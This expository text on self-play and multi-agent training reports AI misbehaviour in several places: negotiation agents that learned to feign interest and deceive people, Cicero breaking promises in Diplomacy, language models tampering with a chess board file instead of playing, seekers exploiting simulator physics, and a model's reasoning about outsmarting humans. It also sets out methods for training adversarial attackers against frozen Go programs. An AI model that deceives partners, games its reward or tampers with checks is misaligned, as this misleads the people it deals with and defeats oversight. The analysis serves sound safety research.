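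Box surfing is a little different because the reward was correct. The designers did want seekers to find hiders, and the gap was in the simulated physics. In both cases, the learning procedure worked properly. It made rewarded actions more likely and had no information about anything the designers had left out.

A strategy can surprise a system's designers without being specification gaming. AlphaGo's move 37 surprised Go experts, but it could not have broken an unwritten rule, because the rules of Go define the whole game. In a simulated arena, someone has to judge whether a new trick is clever play or a fault based on intentions that are not in the code.

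Another experiment by Baker and colleagues shows how hard this can be. They scattered 50 pieces of food around the arena, rewarded seekers for eating it, and penalized the hiders by the same amount. They hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes. This protected the food extremely well, so it scored very well under the reward as written.

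In that experiment, hiders also lost points for standing near the outer wall after the preparation time ended. When the researchers removed this penalty, the hiders found the trap after half as much training, and one of them stayed inside it with the seekers. When the researchers applied the penalty for the whole game, the hiders needed twice as much training as in the original version, and they learned to stay near the center and push the seekers away with a long box. The penalty changed how the hiders built the trap, but they did not build the fort under either version of it.

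The amount and variety of training also affected what the researchers could discover. When they used much smaller batches of data for each update, the players never reached stage 4. When they removed the walls and kept the boxes, starting positions and team sizes the same, only two stages appeared. A smaller or simpler trial run could therefore have missed box surfing.

### Bargaining in English

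In *Deal or No Deal* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook trained agents to bargain with people. Two players see the same set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole set is worth 10 points to each. They exchange messages until one of them declares a deal, and then each states who gets what. If the statements differ, or the players give up, both score zero.

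The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. The trained agents wrote fluent English but compromised too easily. The researchers then had an agent practice with a copy of the imitation model, and used reinforcement learning to raise the agent's score.

When both partners learned at once, their language drifted away from English. This is partly because the reward counts only the items each side ends up with, so words matter only through their effect on the partner. Suppose an agent starts writing "ball ball ball" when it wants three balls. A person might be confused, but a partner that is also learning can work out the right response, and neither agent loses any points.

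Lewis and colleagues prevented most of the drift by keeping the partner fixed, so that the learning agent always negotiated with a model of how people talk. They also made one update from the human conversations after every four from reinforcement learning. They measured the remaining drift by the model's perplexity on human messages, which is roughly the number of words it is choosing between at each point. Perplexity rose only from 5.47 to 5.86.

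When Facebook's bargaining agents drifted into a private language, the researchers kept one partner fixed during training, because they wanted agents that could bargain with people. Their June 2017 paper mentions the drift only briefly and goes on to report how the agents did in conversations with people. Facebook also released the source code. In July, news stories wrongly claimed that Facebook had shut the system down in alarm because its agents had invented their own language.

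### Feigned interest

Some agents also used a form of search. Before each message, the agent drafted 10 candidates, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each one, and sent the candidate with the best average result.

In one conversation, an agent of this kind valued two hats at 5 points each and everything else at nothing. It first offered the person the ball and asked for all the other items, including four books that were worthless to it. When the person refused, the agent asked for just the hats and offered the rest. The person accepted, and the agent got all 10 points.

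Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases of such feigned interest, though they did not count them, and concluded that the agents had "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. The people in the training conversations had generally been honest, so imitation alone was unlikely to produce these messages. An agent can arrive at this tactic without any idea of what its partner believes, if it finds that asking early for items that are worthless to it tends to lead to a better deal. The tactic still misleads the person, and nothing in the reward discouraged it.

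The agents also learned habits that worked better on the training partner than on people:

| Agent | Average score with the imitating model | Deals reached | Average score with people | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 88% | 4.7 | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning and search | 8.3 | 94% | 4.6 | 57% |

The second agent still outscored the people it bargained with, who averaged 4.2. But it tended to repeat the same demand in different words, and many people preferred no deal to giving in. It would also begin a message with "I agree" and then make a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate that phrase with reaching a deal, because the phrase usually came near the end of the human conversations.

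Keeping the partner fixed therefore preserved the agent's English. But the partner was a simulated person, and the agent learned to exploit the ways that partner differed from a real person, much as the seekers exploited the simulated physics.

### Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi the players share a single score, so nobody gains by misleading anyone. Each player sees the other's cards but not their own. They try to lay out five colors in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. The game ends early if they play three wrong cards. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out, for example, all of the partner's blue cards. Partners can also agree that a certain hint means "play your newest card".

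Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 programs to play Hanabi with the same self-play method, varying only the design of the network and its random starting numbers. The programs averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when playing with one another. In one pair, the first program gave a particular color hint to mean "discard your first card", but the second treated it as "play your second card". Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, call these private conventions "handshakes".

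Hu and colleagues explain their remedy, other-play, with a simpler game. Two strangers each pick one of ten levers. If they pick the same one, they both get its reward, which is 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Programs trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. But those nine levers are interchangeable, so two programs trained separately match only about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Two strangers who think this through should both pick the lever worth 0.9.

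Other-play gets programs to do this by relabeling the game at random during training. Ordinary self-play looks for a pair of policies with the highest expected score, $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$. Other-play looks for

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\;J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is a relabeling drawn at random from the set $\Phi$ of all those that leave the game itself unchanged. A program that favors lever 3 will find its relabeled partner pulling any of the nine with equal probability. The lever worth 0.9 is the only one of its kind, so relabeling does not affect it.

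In Hanabi, the relabeling swaps the colors, so a program cannot rely on a convention like "blue means discard" if its partner may see the same cards as red.

| Training method | Average score with a copy | Average score with the other programs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also learning to predict which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
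| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods score almost the same when agents play with copies of themselves. Anyone who looked only at these scores would have no reason to choose other-play, or even to suspect a problem.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two of the programs. The members averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play program and 9.15 with a strong self-play program. On the same decks, the other-play program scored higher 15 times, lower three times and the same twice. The test was small, but the self-play program was a demanding comparison because it averaged 20.99 with programs that differed from it only in their starting numbers.

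Other-play does not rule out every private convention. One program learned to use a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colors are swapped. The method also requires someone to know which relabelings leave the game unchanged, and Cui and colleagues point out that finding them can be computationally hard. They succeeded with a different method, which trains several levels of player at the same time, each learning to respond to the level below. Hu and colleagues had tried a version of this idea in 2020 without success.

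*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) has a program learn its own relabelings, including some that go beyond swapping colors. Hanabi programs trained with 11 of these learned transformations scored 23.59 on the paper's version of the other-play test, and 23.34 after the transformations were applied to them. The transformations therefore turn good strategies into others that are almost as good, much as a true relabeling would. This result does not show how well people could play with the programs.

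### Diplomacy without human data

Diplomacy combines conflict with cooperation. Seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. An attack often needs help from another player's army, which must support the exact move the attacker makes. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they communicate only through their moves.

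Earlier programs had learned from people. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained DipNet on more than 150,000 human games in *No Press Diplomacy*. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without any human games. DORA combined neural networks with search much as AlphaZero does, but because Diplomacy players move simultaneously, its search looked for an approximate equilibrium among the moves available that turn.

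DORA first trained on a popular two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It averaged a score of 78 per cent against top players over 26 games, after a correction for luck. This version is zero-sum, so the theoretical guarantee for self-play applies in the limit. Another program trained specifically to beat DORA won about 90 per cent of their games, which shows that DORA was still some way from that limit.

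With seven players the guarantee no longer applies. An equal share of the score would be 14.3 per cent.

| One player | Six opponents | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot, a stronger program based on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3.2% or 7.5%, depending on which run played alone |

DORA was good enough to beat six copies of DipNet despite their different habits, but not six copies of SearchBot. The last row is the most informative because all seven players in it learned by the same method. If six players always support an attack from the north and the seventh always attacks from the south, the attack fails even though both plans are reasonable.

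### Tying the program to human play

One might expect a program to keep human conventions if it simply starts from human games. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues found that this was not enough, because self-play gradually moved the program away from them. They kept a fixed copy of a policy trained to imitate people, $\tau$, and penalized each player $i$ for departing from it throughout training:

$$u_i(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\Vert\,\tau_i).$$

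Here $u_i$ is the player's expected reward, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far its policy is from the human one, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Once the planning algorithm has run long enough, it chooses each action $a$ with probability proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, where $Q(a)$ is the action's average reward.

Suppose people choose order A 90 per cent of the time and order B 10 per cent, and B is worth 0.1 more. With $\lambda=0.1$, the program chooses B 23 per cent of the time. With $\lambda=0.01$, it almost always chooses B. If the two orders are equally good, it follows the human proportions whatever the value of $\lambda$. The program can therefore improve on human play when one order is better, and it follows human habits when the choice is otherwise arbitrary.

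The researchers assumed that other players vary in how closely they follow human habits, so their program, Diplodocus, planned for opponents with a range of values of $\lambda$. It then used a very low value to choose its own orders. As a result, it expected fairly human behavior from the other players but chose its own orders mainly to win.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus, DORA and one other program in 200 games against 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, with average scores of 27 and 26 per cent. DORA ranked 32nd with 13 per cent. They caution that the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. Three expert players also judged the games without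 knowing which program was which, and all chose a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

DORA's 13 per cent is close to an equal share, so it could still compete with people despite its unfamiliar conventions. But because of those conventions, it lost the large advantage it had in the two-player game.

### Cicero and the argument over deception

In November 2022, Meta's researchers presented Cicero in *Science*. Cicero played the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate through written messages. It combined a language model trained on human games with planning that stayed close to human play. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game.

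The researchers tried to make Cicero honest by training it to write messages that matched its planned moves, and they described it as largely honest and helpful. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in a 2023 survey, *AI Deception*. In one of their examples, Cicero was playing France and agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea, then promised to help England defend against one.

Plans change quickly in Diplomacy, so many of the promises Cicero broke may have matched its plans when it made them. That defense is weak here, because the agreement with Germany came before the promise. Lying is also allowed and common in Diplomacy, so Cicero's conduct was normal for the game, but this does not show that the researchers described it accurately. Even if Cicero's messages match its next planned moves, they can still mislead someone about later turns.

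### How reassuring the repairs are

One can reasonably find these cases reassuring, because the researchers found the faults themselves, the faults did no harm outside a game, and the repairs were often simple, such as adding a penalty, training with a fixed partner, shuffling colors or keeping the agent's play close to human play. Baker and colleagues even presented box surfing as one of their most interesting results.

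The right fix depends on the kind of failure, and pairing a program with a copy of itself is one way to identify it. The Hanabi programs play almost perfectly with copies of themselves, so their reward was right, but they lacked experience with other partners. A box-surfing seeker keeps surfing no matter who it plays against, so the designers have to change the physics or accept the trick.

But the reassuring view assumes that somebody will notice the fault. The seekers' reward goes up whether they find hiders by skill or through a flaw in the simulator, so people had to watch the games to tell the difference. Baker and colleagues expect this to become impractical as environments grow. Private conventions are even easier to miss, because agents that rely on them score well in training and do badly only when someone pairs them with a different partner.

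Fixing an unintended strategy or convention also requires data or knowledge that the designers may not have. Diplodocus required a large collection of human games, and other-play required knowing that Hanabi's colors are interchangeable. In the food experiment, the researchers knew exactly what the hiders were doing, but changing the penalty still did not get the hiders to build a fort.

Newer systems have the same kind of fault. In 2025 Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language models to win against a strong chess engine. Some of the models tampered with the file that stored the board position instead of trying to outplay the engine. The researchers caught this because they were looking for it, and again only a game was at stake.

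Hu and colleagues give the higher-stakes example of self-driving cars from different companies meeting in unfamiliar traffic. Each company could train its own cars together until they never collided with one another, but the companies might not find out whether their cars' conventions matched until the cars met on a public road.

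## The weakness that self-play left in superhuman Go programs

In 2022, researchers found a way to beat one of the strongest Go programs in almost every game, using a strategy that loses to beginners. Go is where self-play should be most likely to produce reliable players, because it has exact rules and a zero-sum result, and so lacks the loose rewards and private conventions that caused trouble in hide-and-seek and Hanabi.

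The program was KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019 and many professionals use to study Go. It learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and by 2022 its strongest network had trained on about 57 million games.

### Training an attacker against a frozen opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, known as an adversarial policy, solely to beat KataGo. KataGo did not change during training, and the attacker learned only from its own moves so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

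On the board, the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player. It could also run any position through KataGo's neural network and read the output, but it had no access to the weights. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas AlphaZero's search predicts the opponent's replies with AlphaZero's own network.

The attacker started with random weights and would have lost every game to KataGo at full strength. The team therefore trained it first against an early, weak version of KataGo, then against stronger versions, and then against deeper search as its results improved.

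The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. But when KataGo searched with eight simulations per move, the attacker's win rate fell to 15 per cent, and a hand-written rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

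The team then trained a new attacker against KataGo with that rule in place, and it found a much more serious weakness. It used about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute and a million games, fewer than 2 per cent of KataGo's total. These are its results with the passing rule switched off again:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 100% | 1,000 |
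| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 simulations per move. At 10 million simulations, a move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer.

The attacker is nevertheless a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So a beginner can beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. This cycle connects a beginner to a superhuman program, whereas cycles in Czarnecki and colleagues' picture of games as spinning tops connect strategies of similar strength.

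### The encircled group

In Go, stones of the same color that are connected along the board's lines form a group. A player captures a group by occupying all of its liberties, which are the empty points next to it.

The attacker first places a few stones, often a square of four, in an area where they look certain to be captured. KataGo's stones eventually form a ring around them, and the attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo can still save the ring by capturing some of the stones inside or by breaking out, but it usually plays elsewhere. Wang and colleagues think that even someone who has played for only a few months might find the right move. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before it loses the ring.

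In one game the team analysed, the attacker placed its square of four at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin at any time before move 189.

Deeper search helps to some extent. The team took ten positions from games against an earlier version of the attacker, in which KataGo had made its losing mistake with 1,600 simulations. With 500,000, it chose a winning move in eight of them. After further training against deeper search, the attacker set its traps further ahead, so that KataGo's last chance to escape came about eight moves before the capture instead of six. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million simulations, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

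### From the attacker to a human player

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned the strategy from the attacker's game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same server, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team had set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a professional would almost certainly beat any opponent, human or machine.

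Other Go programs have the same flaw as KataGo. Without any further training, the attacker won 6 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero by hand. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as other programs that lose to this kind of attack.

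### Why millions of games did not reveal it

KataGo got little practice with rings in self-play because they rarely form in normal play and its opponents shared its blind spot, so neither side had a reason to surround one. But KataGo handles many other unfamiliar positions well, so there must be another reason why it judges rings so badly.

Wu suggested that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone and cannot detect when that information has returned to its starting point. It would then count a ring's liberties repeatedly and evaluate the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues examined the network's internal activity to see where the misjudgment arises. They changed a stone or two to break the ring while keeping the state of the game almost the same, and KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. A few units late in the network responded strongly to the difference.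 This is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error, but it does not show that the network counts liberties repeatedly.

Another possible cause was the type of network. All the affected programs appear to use convolutional networks, which build up a representation of the board from small neighborhoods of points. A rule that such a network learns for small groups might fail on a large ring. A reader who commented on the team's post *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* suspected this and predicted that training would only move the weakness around.

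In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether the flaw depends on convolution by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. The program had never played against a convolutional one, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker won 2.5 per cent of its games against the program at 512 simulations per move. An attacker with further training won 78 per cent at 65,536 simulations per move. Convolution is therefore not necessary for the flaw, although a much deeper transformer might avoid it.

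This leaves self-play as a likely cause. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that plays only against an opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way may explore too little and settle on a way of judging groups that fails on rings. The team has not tested this directly. A fair test would need an equally strong Go program trained against more varied opponents. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, says the cause may also lie partly in the strategy of Go itself.

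### Training on the attacks

Wu had begun repairing KataGo before the cause of the weakness was clear. In December 2022, he started about one in every 1,250 of its self-play games from positions with the attack already under way, and he later increased the share. By May 2023, the original attacker could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used search. But after more training against the repaired network, the attacker won 47 per cent of its games at 4,096 simulations, still by encircling a ring.

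Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions. Against the December 2023 network, one new attacker won 65 per cent of its games with a ring. Another won 91 per cent at 512 simulations with the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This saves a doomed group of the attacker's stones. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

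Wu added positions from both attacks to the training. By May 2024, the ring attacker's win rate had fallen to 3 per cent and the gift attacker's to zero. The researchers then trained another attacker, which used a larger ring and won 75 per cent of its games at 4,096 simulations.

The researchers also tried a more thorough repair. Over nine rounds, they trained a copy of KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then trained the attacker to beat the improved copy. In each round, 18 per cent of KataGo's games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. With enough search, the final version lost only a few per cent of its games against the earlier attackers. But the ninth attacker, which trained against that final version, won 59 per cent of its games against it at 4,096 simulations.

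To check for weaknesses outside this sequence, the team trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81 per cent of its games at 512 simulations, using 5 per cent as much computing as its opponent, but just 4 per cent at 4,096. The repair had therefore made some attacks much harder against deep search. However, the repaired version was weaker than the original KataGo, which won 66 per cent of the games between them at equal search.

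| Program under attack | New attacker's win rate | Program's simulations per move | Attacker's compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 4,096 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 4,096 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 | 467% |

The attackers' compute includes the training of the earlier attackers they started from. The last figure is so high mainly because the transformer had very little training. The rising win rates against KataGo do not show that KataGo became weaker, because each attacker trained differently and the team stopped the first run early to meet a deadline.

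All of these attackers except the one with the gift trick relied on rings. People see only slight differences between the rings and find them equally easy to defend against, but the repaired programs did not generalize from one kind to the next. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might solve this problem. Finding the attacks is the difficult part, since it took 18 times as much computing as the defense in their nine rounds. They did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, so their results don't show how well later versions defend themselves.

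### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind had tried to deal with blind spots in self-play three years before the attack on KataGo. The video game StarCraft II, like rock-paper-scissors, has strategies that beat one another in cycles. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues described their solution in *Nature* in 2019. Their program, AlphaStar, trained in a league with three kinds of player:

- Main agents learned to beat the whole league, and practised most against the opponents that gave them trouble.
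- Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents.
- League exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

The league also kept frozen copies of its players as future opponents. A main exploiter has much the same role as the program that attacked KataGo, except that the player it targets keeps learning from its defeats.

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest level of the game's online ranking, with all three playable races, and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. In the team's comparisons, a more varied league produced players that were harder to exploit. But AlphaStar still lost some games to people, and most of its human opponents had little chance to study it. Its ranking does not show how it would do against an attacker that could play a million games against a frozen copy. Its networks also started by imitating human games, so the league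 did not have to discover every strategy itself.

Wang and colleagues list AlphaStar's league among the methods that may be more robust than self-play but require more computation. Neither they nor Tseng and colleagues tried a league in Go.

A program can become strong without a league. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained by plain self-play in a real-time strategy game with hidden information. After a week of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. These scores don't rule out a flaw like KataGo's, because KataGo was also far stronger than any person when the attacker beat it.

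*GARIP* (2026) measured exploitability directly by freezing trained programs and training new attackers against them. Plain self-play was easier to exploit than a method that also learns from a running average of its past policies, but only in games where plain self-play cycled between strategies. In one game where it did not cycle, plain self-play was the hardest method to exploit, and attackers won only a quarter of their games against it. KataGo may have a different problem, since its training seems to have neglected rings rather than cycled through ways to play them.

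Researchers have also used attackers that learn against language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) studied prompt injection, in which someone plants text to override a model's instructions. Defending models became more resistant when the attackers kept training alongside them than when the attackers were frozen, and the improvement carried over to tests not used in training. In Go, researchers exposed the remaining weaknesses only by training attackers against the finished program.

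### How much the flaw matters

The flaw hardly matters for people who use KataGo to review their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited it in three years of use. Finding it took the researchers a million games and a copy of the network that they could query freely. Developers can defend against any particular attack fairly easily once they know about it.

But once someone has found an attack, others can use it without repeating the search. Pelrine needed only the game records to beat a program that the attacker had never trained against. Rings are rare in ordinary play, but this protects KataGo only while its opponents do not know about them or have no reason to use them. A program that trades on financial markets, one of Wang and colleagues' examples, would face rivals who could make money from a similar flaw until someone repaired it.

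KataGo's strength is good evidence of how it will do against opponents who are trying to play Go well, but poor evidence of how it will do in positions that such opponents never create. Its own confidence gives no warning in those positions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so the result does not prove that every strong system has a flaw this easy to exploit, but it does show that a developer cannot rule out such a flaw by pointing to a record of wins.

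Tseng and colleagues propose measuring reliability by the least computing needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. A successful attack sets an upper limit on this number, but a failed one proves little, because another method may succeed with less computing. Against the KataGo of 2022, an attacker needed about 1,200 days of computing on one graphics processor to win 94 per cent of games at 4,096 simulations. Against the network of May 2024, the best attacker they found had used about 3,700 days, including the training it inherited, and won 75 per cent. Wu's repairs had increased the computing needed for the known kind of attack, but it was still less than a tenth of what it took to train KataGo.

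## Language models that set their own exercises

A Go program can practice indefinitely by playing against itself, because each game brings new positions and the rules decide who won. A language model learning to reason also needs exercises, but people have usually written them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem in mathematics or programming and receives a reward if a verifier accepts its answer. A verifier is a check outside the model, such as an answer key or a computer that runs the model's code.

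*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for relying less on people. Experts' examples are expensive and hard to produce in large numbers, and once a model does as well as the people who teach it, their feedback may no longer help it improve.

Several research groups have tried self-play as a substitute. One copy of the model, the proposer, invents a task, and another copy, the solver, attempts it. A verifier or a judge scores the answer, and training uses the scores to improve both copies. The two copies often share weights and differ only in their instructions.

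### Exercises made from programs

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built their exercises from short Python programs. Each exercise consists of a program, an input, and the output the program gives for that input. The solver sees some of this and has to work out the rest.

| Task | What the solver sees | What it must find | How the Python interpreter checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
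| Deduction | Program and input | The output | Compares the answer with the real output |
| Abduction | Program and output | An input that gives this output | Runs the program on the suggested input |
| Induction | Some inputs and outputs, with a short message | The program | Runs the new program on all the inputs, including some the solver has not seen |

One of their programs sorts a list of numbers, multiplies the smallest by the length of the list, the next by one less, and so on, then adds up the results. For the list 4, 3, 2, 1 it gives 20, because 1×4 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×1 = 20. In a deduction task, the solver would have to work out that the result is 20. In an abduction task, it would have to find a list that gives 20, and a list containing only the number 20 would be as good an answer as the original. In an induction task, it would see several lists with their totals and have to write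 the program.

The interpreter also replaces the answer key. The proposer writes only a program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program on that input to get the output. It rejects programs that crash, that use certain forbidden modules, or that give different results when run twice.

Zhao and colleagues gave the model one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged, though they say it could have started without one. The prompt for each new deduction or abduction task includes six of the proposer's earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

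### How the proposer earns its reward

A proposer that earned a reward for every valid task could keep setting trivial ones. If it earned a reward whenever the solver failed, it could set impossible ones. Absolute Zero avoids both by having the solver try each task eight times. If $s$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1,\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

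If the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, $s$ is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. The reward would be 0.875 for one success and 0.125 for seven. It is zero if the solver always fails or always succeeds.

Zhao and colleagues say this favors tasks of moderate difficulty, although the formula gives its highest reward for a single success. Aiming for a single success is risky because a solver with a one-in-eight chance on each attempt will fail all eight about a third of the time, and the proposer will then get no reward. If the solver has a chance $p$ of solving a task on each attempt, the average reward is $(1-p)-(1-p)^8$, which is highest when $p$ is about 26 per cent, or about 2 successes in 8.

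The solver gets 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format, and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. The proposer's programs became more complex and varied during training, though the reward did not directly measure either quality.

### Gains on coding and mathematics

Zhao and colleagues trained several models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and tested them on problems written by people. The table compares two 7-billion-parameter versions, one general and one specialized in code, each with models that started from the same version and trained on curated problems.

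| Starting model | Further training | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code version | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Code version | 22,000 curated coding problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Code version | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| General version | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General version | 57,000 curated science and mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
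| General version | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

Absolute Zero scored 50.4, beating the best earlier model of its size, which scored 48.6, but the two had different starting points. When both started from the general version, the model trained on human-curated problems scored 1.8 points higher. Absolute Zero's results were therefore close to those from training on such problems, and sometimes better.

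The gain in mathematics is more surprising, because the model practised only on Python programs. Models trained on curated coding problems improved in mathematics by an average of only 0.65 points. Some of the tests are very small, however. The code version's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest with 30 questions, rose from 6.7 to 20 per cent, which is four more right answers.

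### What "zero data" leaves out

Unlike AlphaZero, which started with random weights, Absolute Zero started with models that had already learned Python, English and a good deal of mathematics from an enormous amount of mostly human-written text. The "zero" in its name means only that people supplied no exercises for the last stage of training.

The results depended heavily on that earlier learning. Among the code versions, the average score rose by 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for the 7-billion model and 13.2 for the 14-billion model. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which started much weaker, gained only 3.2 points and still scored just 6.8 in mathematics. Alibaba's own instruction-following version of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.0 in mathematics, not far below Absolute Zero's 39.1. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to use knowledge the model already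 had.

People also chose the three kinds of task, wrote the two reward rules and the proposer's instructions, and supplied the interpreter. They wrote the learning procedure too, and it did not change.

Training the proposer accounted for only about a fifth of the seven-point gain. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the general version averaged 45.4 instead of 46.8. The proposer still changed as the solver learned, because it used the solver's current weights.

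### The "uh-oh moment"

At step 132 of training, the Llama version produced reasoning that worried Zhao and colleagues. It proposed an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" to puzzle other models and "your peers". It gave the aim as to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

Zhao and colleagues called this the "uh-oh moment". They report several instances of worrying reasoning from the Llama version but print only this one.

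The passage appears to come from a turn in which the model was proposing a task. The human-written instructions for that role call for a program that demands deep reasoning, and describe a "test subject" who will try to solve it in what is "meant to be an I.Q. test". The passage reads like an exaggerated version of that assignment.

It does show that the training had no means of discouraging such text. The interpreter checks only programs and answers, so the content of the reasoning does not affect the reward. In an example with the sorting program described above, the solver wrongly decided that some of the outputs it had received were mistaken, but still wrote the correct program. A verifier that checks only the program would accept that solution. Developers who want to know what a model writes in its reasoning have to read it or build another tool that does.

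One passage cannot show that the model had a lasting aim concerning people, or that it would have acted on one. It also cannot show that self-play caused the wording, since the original Llama model might write similar lines given the same instructions. Researchers could test this by giving the original and self-play-trained models the same few thousand prompts and counting such passages. Without those counts, there is little reason to be reassured either, because the instructions may explain this passage but not others.

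On the Effective Altruism Forum, alapmi used the episode to raise a broader issue. Methods for training models on human feedback usually assume a fixed environment, but in Absolute Zero the learner sets its own tasks. People still limited those tasks fairly tightly, since each had to be a short Python program. The issue matters more for systems that can set themselves tasks on any subject.

### Exercises that no interpreter can mark

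Researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, tried this with general instructions. In Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, a challenger writes a request, a solver responds, and a reward model (a neural network that estimates how good an answer is) scores the response. The challenger's basic reward is the negative of the solver's average score, so it is higher when the solver does worse.

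Unlike Absolute Zero's proposer, this challenger gets no penalty for generating impossible tasks. After 500 rounds of training, it generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones, and after 1,000, a request for instructions for building a submarine that dives to 100 meters using only a 12-liter scuba tank of air.

Some runs ended in what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not this helped. To address this, the team had the original model score the quality of each exchange on a seven-point scale and added that score to both players' rewards. They also penalized the players for moving too far from the original model, partly to stop the challenger from writing meaningless strings. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

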